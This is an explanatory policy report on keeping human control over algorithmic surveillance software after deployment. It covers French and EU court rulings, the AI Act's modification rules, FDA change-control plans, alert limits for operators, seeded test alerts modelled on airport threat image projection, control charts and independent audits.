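In June 2018, the Conseil constitutionnel ruled in decision 2018-765 DC that a public authority deciding by algorithm alone must be able to explain each decision to the person concerned. The court concluded that an authority therefore may not base an individual decision solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

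The reason is partly practical. If software adjusts its rules every night, an official can't explain a refusal from March by examining the version running in June. Someone must have approved and kept the version used for that decision.

The prohibition allows software to work out new rules from data if an official validates them before they take effect. It also covers only decisions based solely on the algorithm. It would not apply to a bag detector that learned in use, because an alert is not a decision about anyone.

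The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2022, in its ruling on air passenger records (case C-817/19). The directive on those records lets national units check bookings against databases or "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

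This applies even though an officer reviews every match. Under the French decision, the prohibition doesn't cover a system if a human makes the decision. The EU court reasoned that self-learning could make human review pointless, because a reviewer who can't find out why the program flagged a traveller has nothing to check the match against. The traveller would also struggle to challenge the result in court.

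"Pre-determined" does not mean permanent. The directive requires the units to review their criteria regularly, so people must be ready to change them.

The ruling is harder to apply to a frozen model, which doesn't change without human intervention. But a large neural network is as hard to explain when frozen as when it is learning, so the court's concern about unexplained matches applies to both. A unit that wanted to use a frozen network would have a good argument based on the court's wording, but a weaker one based on its reasoning.

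Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated self-learning as a matter of degree in a judgment of 16 February 2023. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws that let the police use software to link and analyse data from many files. Hesse was already using software from Palantir, an American company. The judges warned that learning systems could move further and further from their original human programming. People might then be unable to follow how the software reached its results, and the state could lose control of it.

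The German court did not forbid such systems outright, but it held that the police need stronger grounds to use more intrusive methods of analysis. A legislature that wants to let the police analyse data on weaker grounds must restrict the data and the methods, for example by excluding self-learning systems in the statute. The laws of Hamburg and Hesse were not strict enough, so the court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

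These rulings cover changes that nobody decided to make. Somebody decided on each change at the station, so a ban on self-learning would not prevent any of them, provided a person approved the retrained model before it went into service.

### Change under human command

The Conseil constitutionnel's 2023 decision on the Olympics law does not ban software that learns. Paragraph 44 requires that people be able to verify the software's criteria and data for as long as it operates, "in particular" if it relies on learning. Risk management must be able to prevent and correct bias and misuse. Paragraph 45 extends human "control and mastery" to the systems' possible developments (*éventuelles évolutions*).

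On the weakest reading, people have mastered a change if someone decided to make it. A stricter reading would require that person to know its likely effects before it goes live, and perhaps to be able to reverse it. The 2018 decision supports the stricter reading, because nobody can explain how a system handled a case without knowing how the latest update changed the system.

However, paragraph 45 sets out no procedure. The court did not specify which changes need a new test, who must approve them or whether anyone has to inform the prefect or the CNIL.

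Retraining the bag detector is plainly a development of the system, and raising its threshold most likely is too. The camera is a more doubtful case, since only the picture changes and the software and its settings stay the same. Paragraph 44 may help because it applies throughout the system's operation, whether or not anyone has altered the software. A deployer that has to correct bias must look for it, including bias that comes from a new view of the concourse. But the decision does not specify any event or date that would oblige the deployer to look.

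### Planned and unplanned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act sets out a procedure for high-risk systems only. It would not cover most bag detectors, but it would generally cover face matching from December 2027.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same deployer. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

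Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A face matcher could therefore adjust itself every night without a new assessment, as long as it stayed within the limits the provider had described. A passenger-record unit still could not use self-learning criteria of this kind, because the directive on passenger records has a stricter rule.

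The provider carries out the assessment for most of the uses listed in Annex III. Biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body, but a provider that has fully applied the relevant European standards can choose to assess them itself. The company that wants to change a system may therefore also decide whether it had planned the change, whether the change affects compliance and whether the new version passes.

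A series of small changes can also avoid review. Suppose a face matcher finds 95% of the people on a watchlist who pass the camera, and the provider regards an update that lowers this by one percentage point as too small to affect compliance. After five such updates, the system finds only 90%, but none of them led to a new assessment. To prevent this, the provider would have to compare each version with the one it originally assessed as well as with the previous version.

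The Act also has rules for problems that develop after the sale. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. A bag detector that is frozen in use could also develop such a loop if the provider retrained it on confirmed alerts, but this part of Article 15(4) arguably wouldn't apply because the detector would not be learning in use.

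Article 72 requires providers to monitor how each system performs throughout its lifetime, using data from deployers and other sources. This could reveal drift that no single operator would notice. But the duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of police forces. If the police treat the outcomes of their stops as sensitive, the provider may never learn how often its software was wrong.

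The Act treats older systems more leniently. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that was already in use when the rules took effect must meet the Act's requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private stadium with an old face matcher has no such deadline, which gives it a reason to avoid major updates, including ones that would make the software more accurate.

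### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter way of approving changes to medical devices in advance. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can release a new version under the plan, without a new application, only if the version achieves the results the plan specifies.

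A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes a situation similar to that of a control room. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. An approved plan could allow this, as long as the software still detected real instability at least as well as before. If the manufacturer also wanted to claim that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it would have to go back to the FDA.

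A plan for a bag detector could likewise let the provider reduce false alerts only if the new version still found as many abandoned bags in a test.

The main difference between the FDA's method and the AI Act's is that, under the FDA's, a public body examines the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. The FDA's method also depends on the plan being specific, because a plan to "improve performance using new data" would permit almost anything. The FDA therefore recommends a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can verify.

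Surveillance systems would be harder to test in this way. Hospital staff usually find out whether a patient's condition became unstable, whereas a railway may never learn about a bag its software missed. The provider would need footage in which somebody had already identified every abandoned bag.

### Retraining, thresholds and a moved camera

The table applies each approach to the three changes at the station. The AI Act column uses the rules for high-risk systems, though the detector probably isn't one, and the last column holds only if a regulator could approve change plans for such software.

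| | Ban on self-learning | Human mastery (2023 decision) | AI Act | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model | Allowed if a person validates the new version | Covered, but with no set test | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Allowed if the new version passes the agreed tests |
| The railway raises the threshold | Not covered | Probably covered, but with no set test | Usually no new assessment if the provider planned for that setting | Depends on the range in the plan |
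| A technician moves a camera | Not covered | Doubtful | Probably no new assessment, but the deployer must watch the results | Covered only if the plan includes changes at individual sites |

The AI Act deals best with retraining, because the provider carries it out and so knows it has happened. It deals less well with changes to the threshold, because a deployer can choose any setting the provider's documents allow without a new assessment, however much the errors change. Under the Act, neither of the British police chiefs' threshold changes in 2024 would have required a new assessment if the provider had planned for both settings.

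A deployer that changes a system beyond the planned range takes a legal risk. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment. A police force might therefore have to prove that software it did not write still complies, so it has good reason to ask the provider before making such a change.

Moving the camera does not modify the AI system. The nearest rule is in Article 26, which requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the new view includes a mirror or a luggage trolley park that confuses the detector, the deployer would arguably have to act. But it would first have to notice the problem, and it is not required to test the system after moving the camera.

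Data protection law comes closer to covering all three changes. Under Article 35(11) of the GDPR, an organisation must review its impact assessment, where necessary, at least when the risk from its processing changes. This applies whether the change in risk comes from new software, a new setting or a new view. The weakness is that the organisation itself judges whether the risk has changed, and it may need to run a test to find out. The directive on police data requires an impact assessment before risky processing begins but has no equivalent provision on reviewing it later.

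### Does freezing a system freeze its errors?

The strictest control over change, forbidding every version except the approved one, would also preserve that version's errors. Britain's Police National Database kept using old face-search software after the supplier had released versions that it said were less biased. A rule that makes every update slow and expensive could lead to more cases like this, and the delay would harm the people whom the old version misidentifies.

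Delaying an update for review can do a lot of harm. Suppose a detector raises 100 false alerts a day and an update would halve that number. If the review takes six months, operators will deal with about 9,000 false alerts that the update would have prevented. Now suppose the provider installs the update at once and it doubles the false alerts instead. Operators would probably complain within days, and if the provider withdrew the update after a week, it would have caused 700 extra alerts.

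On these figures, updating first and checking later looks better, but the calculation changes if the faulty update makes the detector miss more bags. Operators would see fewer alerts, nobody would complain and the update might stay in place for a year. An update that shifts errors onto one group of people without changing the total might also go unnoticed. Prior review is therefore most valuable for failures that operators can't see.

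A provider can't easily sort its updates into safe and risky ones. An update intended to reduce false alerts may do so by making the system miss more bags, which only a test for misses will reveal. A quick test before every update, with a fuller review for larger changes, would avoid most of the delay without relying on the provider's good intentions. Going back to the last approved version should need no new approval, though staff should check that it still suits the site.

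None of the courts required a permanent freeze. But a frozen model has a legal advantage, because an expert can reproduce a challenged alert by running the same image through the same version. A provider that archives each version can keep this advantage and still correct errors.

### How France renewed its trial

An expiry date can bring changes that every other rule has missed under review, because the whole arrangement comes up for decision again. The French constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited purpose and period. In its 2023 decision, the Conseil constitutionnel noted that Parliament had set a precise limit of 31 March 2025. It added in paragraph 48 that, when deciding whether to make the system permanent, Parliament would have to act on the results of the evaluation and, given the intrusion on privacy, consider how effective the software had been at preventing harm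 to public order. The court could then, in light of that evaluation, re-examine whether the system was constitutional.

Parliament has so far extended the trial three times without declaring it permanent, and the first extension never took effect.

| Date | Event | End of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Olympics law creates the trial | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | The court strikes out an extension | Unchanged, and already past |
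| March 2026 | The law on the 2030 Winter Games revives the trial | 2027 |
| August 2026 | The court upholds most of the RIPOST security law | 31 December 2030 |

The first attempt failed on procedural grounds. Legislators had added the extension to a bill on public transport security, but French constitutional law requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link with the original bill. On 24 April 2025, in decision 2025-878 DC, the court found no such link, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission about another law. The ruling did not depend on whether the software worked or whether operators controlled it.

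By then the trial had expired, and the next extension became law only on 20 March 2026, in an act on the organisation of the 2030 Winter Olympics. According to a committee record from the Assemblée nationale, the rapporteur on the act's security provisions referred to the work of the Comité d'évaluation and to a separate evaluation by two deputies, Martineau and Peu. The rapporteur also argued that those preparing for the Paris Games had run short of time, including with the algorithmic cameras.

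Under that argument, the evaluation is a reason for more testing. That is reasonable after a trial that left important questions open, such as how many events the software missed. But it also means that poor or unclear results can lead to an extension as easily as good ones. The conditions in paragraph 48 are for making the system permanent, so a government can argue that they don't yet apply to another temporary extension. Parliament could keep postponing the decision that the court wanted the evaluation to inform.

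The third extension came through the RIPOST bill, a wide-ranging bill on public order. The bill had lost its article on algorithmic cameras, and the government proposed an amendment at the Assemblée nationale to restore it. Socialist deputies proposed a sub-amendment to keep the 2027 date, arguing that the trial's results were now known, but Parliament chose 2030. Deputies cast their final vote on 21 July 2026, four months after the previous extension had become law, so the revived trial had had little time to produce new evidence.

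### A longer trial in more places

RIPOST also changed what the trial covers. The version put to the final vote, printed by the Assemblée nationale (2026), kept the aim of preventing terrorism and serious harm to people but no longer tied the software to particular events. Authorities could also use it in and around buildings and other places open to the public that face a particular risk, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister would draw up the list of places.

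The prefect's authorisation would still last one month at a time for events. For places at risk because of exceptional circumstances, it could last up to three months, renewable by the prefect. For places permanently at risk, it could last as long as the authorisation for the cameras, normally five years. The bill partly reflected the court's 2023 ruling that a prefect must end an authorisation once its conditions no longer hold, but it required the authorisation only to be suspended.

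In decision 2026-915 DC of 14 August 2026, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law but struck out several parts, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The court kept the extension to 2030 and the wider list of places. La Quadrature du Net, in its review of the final law, describes authorisations of up to three months that prefects can renew for as long as the threat lasts, and warns that this could make the surveillance almost permanent. It doesn't mention the longer authorisations for places permanently at risk. The group strongly opposes the software and would probably have objected to them, so the court may have removed them.

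The extension survived review, but that alone does not show that the court weighed the evaluation as paragraph 48 had envisaged, because judges in this kind of review need not examine every article of a law. The amendments that Parliament voted on did not change the control clause of Article 10, so an operator has no greater powers in the new places than at the Olympics.

Extending the trial to new places is like moving a camera, but on a national scale. The 2024 evaluation mostly covered the software at events that lasted days or weeks, with extra staff and a ministry agent at each calibration. A building where the software runs all year may have fewer people to check the alerts and fewer real incidents among them, which would lower precision even if the software were equally good. The amendments changed places, dates and durations but did not add a new test for these conditions.

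Legislators did reject one further extension. Midy, the deputy behind the bill on detection software in shops, tried to include similar provisions in RIPOST, but the joint committee of the two chambers dropped them, La Quadrature du Net reports.

The same review raises the questions of whether the Comité d'évaluation will continue its work and which companies will supply the software until 2030. If the ministry replaces Wintics, the 2024 results will describe a product that is no longer in use, and Parliament will need a new evaluation before it can decide whether to make the system permanent.

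## What would permanent control take in practice?

Permanent control would require measures at three levels. Operators need the time and authority to judge each alert. The deployer has to detect when the performance of the software or the staff gets worse. Someone outside the organisation has to be able to check the deployer's figures and stop the system. Most of these measures already exist in airports, laboratories or factories, but the organisations in the French trial used few of them.

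### A ceiling on alerts

Limiting the number of alerts per operator protects against overload, and the workload formula gives a starting figure. If a proper check takes 45 seconds and alerts should fill no more than half of an operator's time, the limit is 40 alerts an hour. At 119 alerts an hour, the Cannes film festival would have needed three officers at a time instead of one, or far fewer cameras. The lone officer's night shift lasted nine hours, according to the Comité d'évaluation.

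The limit of forty alerts has no effect unless somebody has decided what happens to the forty-first. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alerts but also hide real events. A supervisor could instead call in a second operator, or switch off the analysis on the least important cameras and tell staff that they can't rely on it there. The supervisor needs the power to do either during a shift.

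The cost is mainly wages. Staffing one post round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people on a 35-hour week, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Where alerts are few, there may be no extra cost. SNCF added no staff for the software, because the operators already on duty could deal with its alerts.

The EU has a comparable rule for airport screeners, who may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out, however, that researchers know little about how performance changes in that time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more items after ten minutes. This evidence supports limiting both the number of alerts and the length of a watch, but it doesn't show what the limits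 should be in a control room.

### The power to say no

A pause button would let operators pause a camera that keeps flagging the same bench. Operators in the French trial had no such button, and adding one should cost the provider little. A paused camera might stay paused, so each pause should end automatically and appear on the supervisor's screen. A camera that operators pause three times in a week probably needs new settings.

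To use their authority without guessing, operators also need better information, such as the seconds of video before an alert and quick access to neighbouring cameras.

An operator's authority to dismiss an alert depends mostly on managers. Managers can easily require the same paperwork for dismissing an alert as for forwarding it. Defending an operator who dismissed an alert for good reasons but turned out to be wrong is harder, and an operator who doubts that their manager would do this has little real authority. The evidence here is indirect and comes mainly from the experiments in which people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

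The European Commission has taken a similar view of authority in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. As Bauer explains, a provider can't take a system out of that class by adding a person who can't actually overturn its output.

Dismissing an alert also has to take effect everywhere the alert was sent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI programming tools, advises checking whether a reviewer's rejection blocks every path to the action. At the school near Baltimore, testing this beforehand could have shown that the principal might still call the police after the security team had cancelled an alert.

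A second reviewer makes sense before grave consequences, such as an arrest or the arrival of armed police. The evidence that two people miss less than one is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't, and they warn that the cost could be prohibitive. Using a second reviewer only for the gravest cases limits the extra work. If two alerts an hour reach that stage and each takes 45 seconds, the second person spends a minute and a half an hour on them. The second reviewer should decide before hearing the first person's conclusion and, if possible, consult something besides the picture the first person saw.

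### Test alerts and the airport precedent

An operator can have all of this and still judge badly. A deployer can measure the operator's judgement with seeded test alerts, which are cases with known answers inserted into the operator's normal work. Similarly, US medical laboratories must analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

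The closest precedent is threat image projection (TIP), which many airports use. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a test. It also records every hit and miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a set level.

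Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test. TIP scores therefore reflect screeners' ability to find real items, but overstate it, because screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the projected ones.

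TIP may also make screeners better, but this is less certain. In a laboratory search, Becker and colleagues found that adding known targets helped people find rare ones, apparently by making targets seem more common rather than through feedback. But the added pictures raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas airport tests add only a few per cent. A later update to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, examined several months of TIP data. The TSA concluded that TIP was effective at keeping screeners vigilant but a poor guide for designing their training.

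Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007), scientists at the British Home Office, proposed using TIP in control rooms in *Threat image projection in CCTV*. Their idea was to superimpose threats at random on live camera pictures during normal shifts. They argued that people in earlier tests had known they were being watched and had probably concentrated harder than usual.

Alert software makes it easier to test operators, because a recorded alert can be added to the queue. The test set needs false alerts as well as true ones, since otherwise an operator who forwards everything gets a perfect score. The software must also intercept the operator's decision before a team sets out for a bag that isn't there. A careful operator may still recognise a test by checking the live picture from the next camera, which won't match the recording. Staff can avoid this problem by leaving real bags on the concourse, and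 the Comité d'évaluation had wanted the organisations in the trial to stage bags, fires and intrusions. Staged events take more work, so a deployer would probably use a few to check the results of the recorded ones.

### How many test alerts are enough?

An operator who catches a share *p* of true alerts has a *pⁿ* chance of catching *n* test alerts in a row. If *p* were 95%, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if an operator catches all 59, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that the true catch rate is above 95%. Showing a catch rate above 99% with the same confidence takes 299 test alerts without a miss. If the deployer allows some misses, it needs more tests.

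| Catch rate to demonstrate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good operators often fail the smallest tests. An operator whose true catch rate is 99% has only a 55% chance of passing a test of 59 alerts with no misses allowed. If the test has 124 alerts and allows two misses, the chance rises to 87%. The deployer has to choose the size of the test beforehand, because adding alerts until the operator passes doesn't show that the operator is good enough.

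SNCF received about 28 alerts a day. If it added test alerts at 4%, the top of the airport range, operators would see roughly one a day. Reaching 59 would take more than seven weeks, about as long as SNCF used the software in the whole trial, and reaching 299 would take nearly nine months. These results would describe the control room as a whole, because eight operators shared the alerts. Testing each operator 59 times would take about 14 months. The test alerts would also have to be of one kind, since an operator who recognises abandoned bags may not recognise the start of a fire.

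A provider that updates its software every month would replace each version before its test was finished. SNCF would collect about 34 test alerts per version. If operators missed none of them, that would be enough to support a catch rate above 91%. To reach 299 a month, SNCF would have to insert ten test alerts a day, more than a third of the number of real alerts.

Testing the software and the operators separately is more practical. The deployer can run 299 recorded events through a new version overnight, without taking up any operator's time. The operators' earlier results remain useful as long as the new version sends them the same sort of alert. If it sends many more alerts, or flags different objects, the operators need to be tested again.

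The software and the operator can each miss an event, so both results count. If the software flags 95% of abandoned bags and the operator correctly passes on 95% of those, the control room responds to only about 90%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, which concerns AI companies' review of their own AI agents, recommends measuring this combined figure.

Some events are too rare for the deployer to wait for real cases. If someone carries a visible weapon past a station's cameras once a year, collecting 59 examples would take 59 years. The deployer has to stage them instead, and the results are reliable only to the extent that the staged cases resemble real ones.

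### What the deployer has to measure

The deployer's cheapest measure is to log every change. The log should record the software version, the thresholds and zones for each camera, who changed them and why, and include a copy of the old settings so that staff can restore them. With this log, the French police would have known which units had BriefCam's facial recognition and when they got it. The contract should require the provider to supply its part of the information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how gaps in what suppliers disclose weaken the deployer's oversight. Somebody at the deployer must also have the power to refuse an update.

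Finding what the software missed takes much more work. If it misses one abandoned bag in every 1,000 hours of footage, staff would have to watch about 3,000 hours to be 95% sure of seeing even one miss. At four times normal speed, that would occupy one person for about 21 weeks. Sampling moments when the detector's score fell just below the threshold is more efficient, but it won't find bags that scored very low.

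Checking other records for events the software missed can take very little work. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a Paralympic venue, the software flagged two police patrols that had walked into a detection zone. The Comité d'évaluation asked whether any other patrol had been there without triggering an alert. The police had not checked, but when they did, they found no others. They said they lacked the time and resources to run such tests. The Comité accepted this explanation for crowd movements, but less readily for simpler events.

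The deployer should also track precision at each site, because a good average can hide one station where nearly every alert is false. Comparing groups of people is harder, because an event detector keeps no record of anyone's ethnicity and creating one would add to the surveillance. A test with volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's test of face matching, avoids this problem.

The share of alerts that operators dismiss is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether they dismissed the right ones. If 10 of 100 alerts are true, one operator might forward those 10 and dismiss the rest, while another forwards two true alerts and eight false ones. Both have dismissed 90%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing how often people overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. That comparison would expose an operator who approves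 everything, but not the second operator. Telling these two operators apart would require test alerts or a review of their individual decisions.

### Control charts and triggers

A control chart distinguishes a real change from ordinary variation. Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, devised it for factories in the 1920s. Staff plot a figure at regular intervals and investigate when it falls outside limits set three standard deviations from its average.

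If a room averages 10 false alerts a day, the weekly average is 70. For counts like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so the weekly limits are about 45 and 95. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one. In the earlier example of new station lighting, false alerts fell from 10 a day to two while the detector missed nearly twice as many bags. Two a day is 14 a week, far below the limit, so staff would see the drop in the first full week. On a daily chart, only a day with no false alerts would fall below the limit.

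To detect smaller changes, staff keep a running total. Each day, they subtract 11 from the number of false alerts and add the result to the total, resetting it to zero if it would go negative. The total will pass 20 after about two and a half weeks if the daily average has risen from 10 to 12, but only about once a year by chance if the average is still 10. These figures hold only if one day's alerts don't affect the next, so a wet fortnight could set off a false alarm. Investigating a false alarm still takes little work, and staff can keep the chart in a spreadsheet.

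A chart is useful only if somebody has to act on it. The deployer should decide how to respond in advance, because by the time a problem appears, staff will have reasons to keep the system running. The following triggers are one possible set.

| Trigger | Response | Who must be able to order it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider delivers a new version | Run the recorded events through it before use | The deployer's technical manager |
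| Someone moves a camera or changes a zone or threshold | Stage an event in front of that camera | The control-room supervisor |
| Weekly alerts leave the limits in either direction | Find the cause and re-validate the site | The deployer's technical manager |
| Operators miss more test alerts than agreed | Reduce their workload, retrain them and test again | The control-room manager |
| The new version misses more than the old one | Roll back to the old version | The deployer, without needing the provider's consent |
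| Nobody can explain a serious error within a set time | Switch off that type of detection | The deployer or the outside authority |

French deployers already did some of this informally. They had calibrated cameras in fine weather, and when storms came at the start of the Olympics, they temporarily switched off the analysis on some of them. When a knock or maintenance work moved a camera, staff had to redraw its zones, which the Comité d'évaluation describes as potentially tedious. Without a fixed rule, a busy team can easily put this off.

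### Who checks the deployer?

An organisation that tests itself may get results that flatter it. In 2015 the TSA found that one of its two covert testing programmes had produced unreliable results, which probably made screeners look better than they were. The agency hired a contractor to run independent tests. GAO found that from 2009 to 2014 some airports had failed to send in their Threat Image Projection (TIP) results, and that nobody had analysed the submitted results nationally.

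An outside authority for surveillance software would need its own test footage, which the provider has never seen, and access to the deployer's logs. It should publish the results for each site, including the number of alerts per operator. The main cost would be specialist staff, but many deployers could share the same test footage.

Testing achieves little without the power to enforce repairs. Defense Daily, citing another GAO audit, reported that inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests of US airport security between 2015 and September 2018, and that the process for fixing them had formally resolved none. An authority therefore needs the power to suspend a system until the deployer has fixed it. In France the prefect already has this power, but the Paris prefect of police also uses the software, so a body that doesn't use it would be better placed to judge it.

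Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm and prove that human oversight works before they use it. The public or its representatives would review the agency's case, and the agency could use the algorithm only with their approval. Green calls this institutional oversight. It would reverse the order of the French trial, in which Parliament relied on human control in 2023 and the evaluation came out in 2025.

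*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways that human oversight could be tested under the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but the staff may still miss the system's errors. The alternative is an experiment that measures how many errors overseers catch while monitoring the system for a set period. This requires people who know how to run such experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They leave open how often to repeat the tests, for instance after an update or a change of staff.

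Before deployment there are no real shifts to observe, but a deployer could use a calibration phase like the French one instead. By inserting ten true test alerts a day, it could reach 59 in six days. Targets would be much more common than in real use, so the result would probably be too good, and the deployer would have to confirm it later at a realistic rate.

### Standards in late 2026

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the AI Act, and the one on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published a version of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in August, and the comment period ended on 7 October. It has sections on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and overriding or safely stopping a system. For remote biometric identification, it also covers the competence of the people who review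 matches and how to keep them independent of each other.

The draft standard addresses many of the measures a control room needs. However, it is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, and it supports the AI Act's high-risk rules, which won't apply to most bag detectors. A town could still write the finished standard into its contract with a provider.

A separate European draft covers logging. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is an international draft for organisations of all types. Meanwhile, national authorities have issued some guidance of their own. In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends building a "forced error mode" into high-risk systems to test whether users trust them too much. This is similar to a seeded test alert.

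### How the tests can mislead

People learn to recognise tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six projected images looked artificial, for example because the bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small, as they estimated that the miss rate at the airport studied would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without badly aligned items.

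Familiarity with the test images may matter more. Buser and colleagues found that scores at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to know the images. As the scores bunched together near the top, the test also became worse at distinguishing between screeners. At the start, about 93 images per person were enough for a usable first indication, but by the end it took 189. If someone could lose their job over a score, the test should be longer still. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images as the average score approaches 90%.

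Providers and managers can game tests too. A provider that obtains the test footage can train its model on it, and a manager can choose easy cases or warn the operators. Keeping the footage secret and having outsiders occasionally stage events make this harder. Rewarding operators for their test scores gives them a reason to look for signs of a test instead of signs of danger, so it is safer to use the scores for training and for setting workloads.

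The software that monitors the system also needs checking. The program that draws the control charts may stop receiving data from one station, and people can mistake the resulting flat line for a sign that nothing is wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that AI monitors can also fail or leave gaps, so that some problems never reach a human reviewer. The deployer can test its monitoring by lowering the detection rate on a copy of the data and seeing whether anyone gets a warning.

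### When a deployer can't meet the conditions

A small town may not have five people for one post, let alone a second reviewer and someone to design a test. It could share a control room with its neighbours, or use the software less. During the Olympics, the Paris police switched the software on three hours before each event and off two hours after it ended. A town could also start with ten cameras and add more only when its operators had time for them.

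If even that is too much for the town, some critics would say it should not use the system. Green's proposal would have the same effect, because it would deny approval to an agency that couldn't show its oversight worked. The usual reply is that cameras without software fail too, as Gill and Spriggs found in British control rooms. A bag detector with a tired operator may still find bags that nobody would otherwise have seen.

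The reply is somewhat persuasive for abandoned bags, where a false alert usually wastes a few minutes. But it depends on the software finding things that matter, and the French results were modest. At SNCF, one alert led to a formal report against a person in a tunnel, and another led to an arrest after someone walked onto the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. At Cannes, the municipal police made no arrests after alerts. Arrests aren't the only purpose, since an alert can also help staff remove a danger. Still, a town that can't test its system can't know whether it would lose much by switching it off.

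The reply is much weaker for facial recognition. If an operator misses a wanted person, the result is the same as it would have been without the software. But a false match can get an innocent person stopped or jailed, and ordinary cameras don't pick people out in that way. A town that can't staff a proper check could reasonably run a bag detector on a few cameras while it gathers evidence, but it should not run face matching on the same terms.
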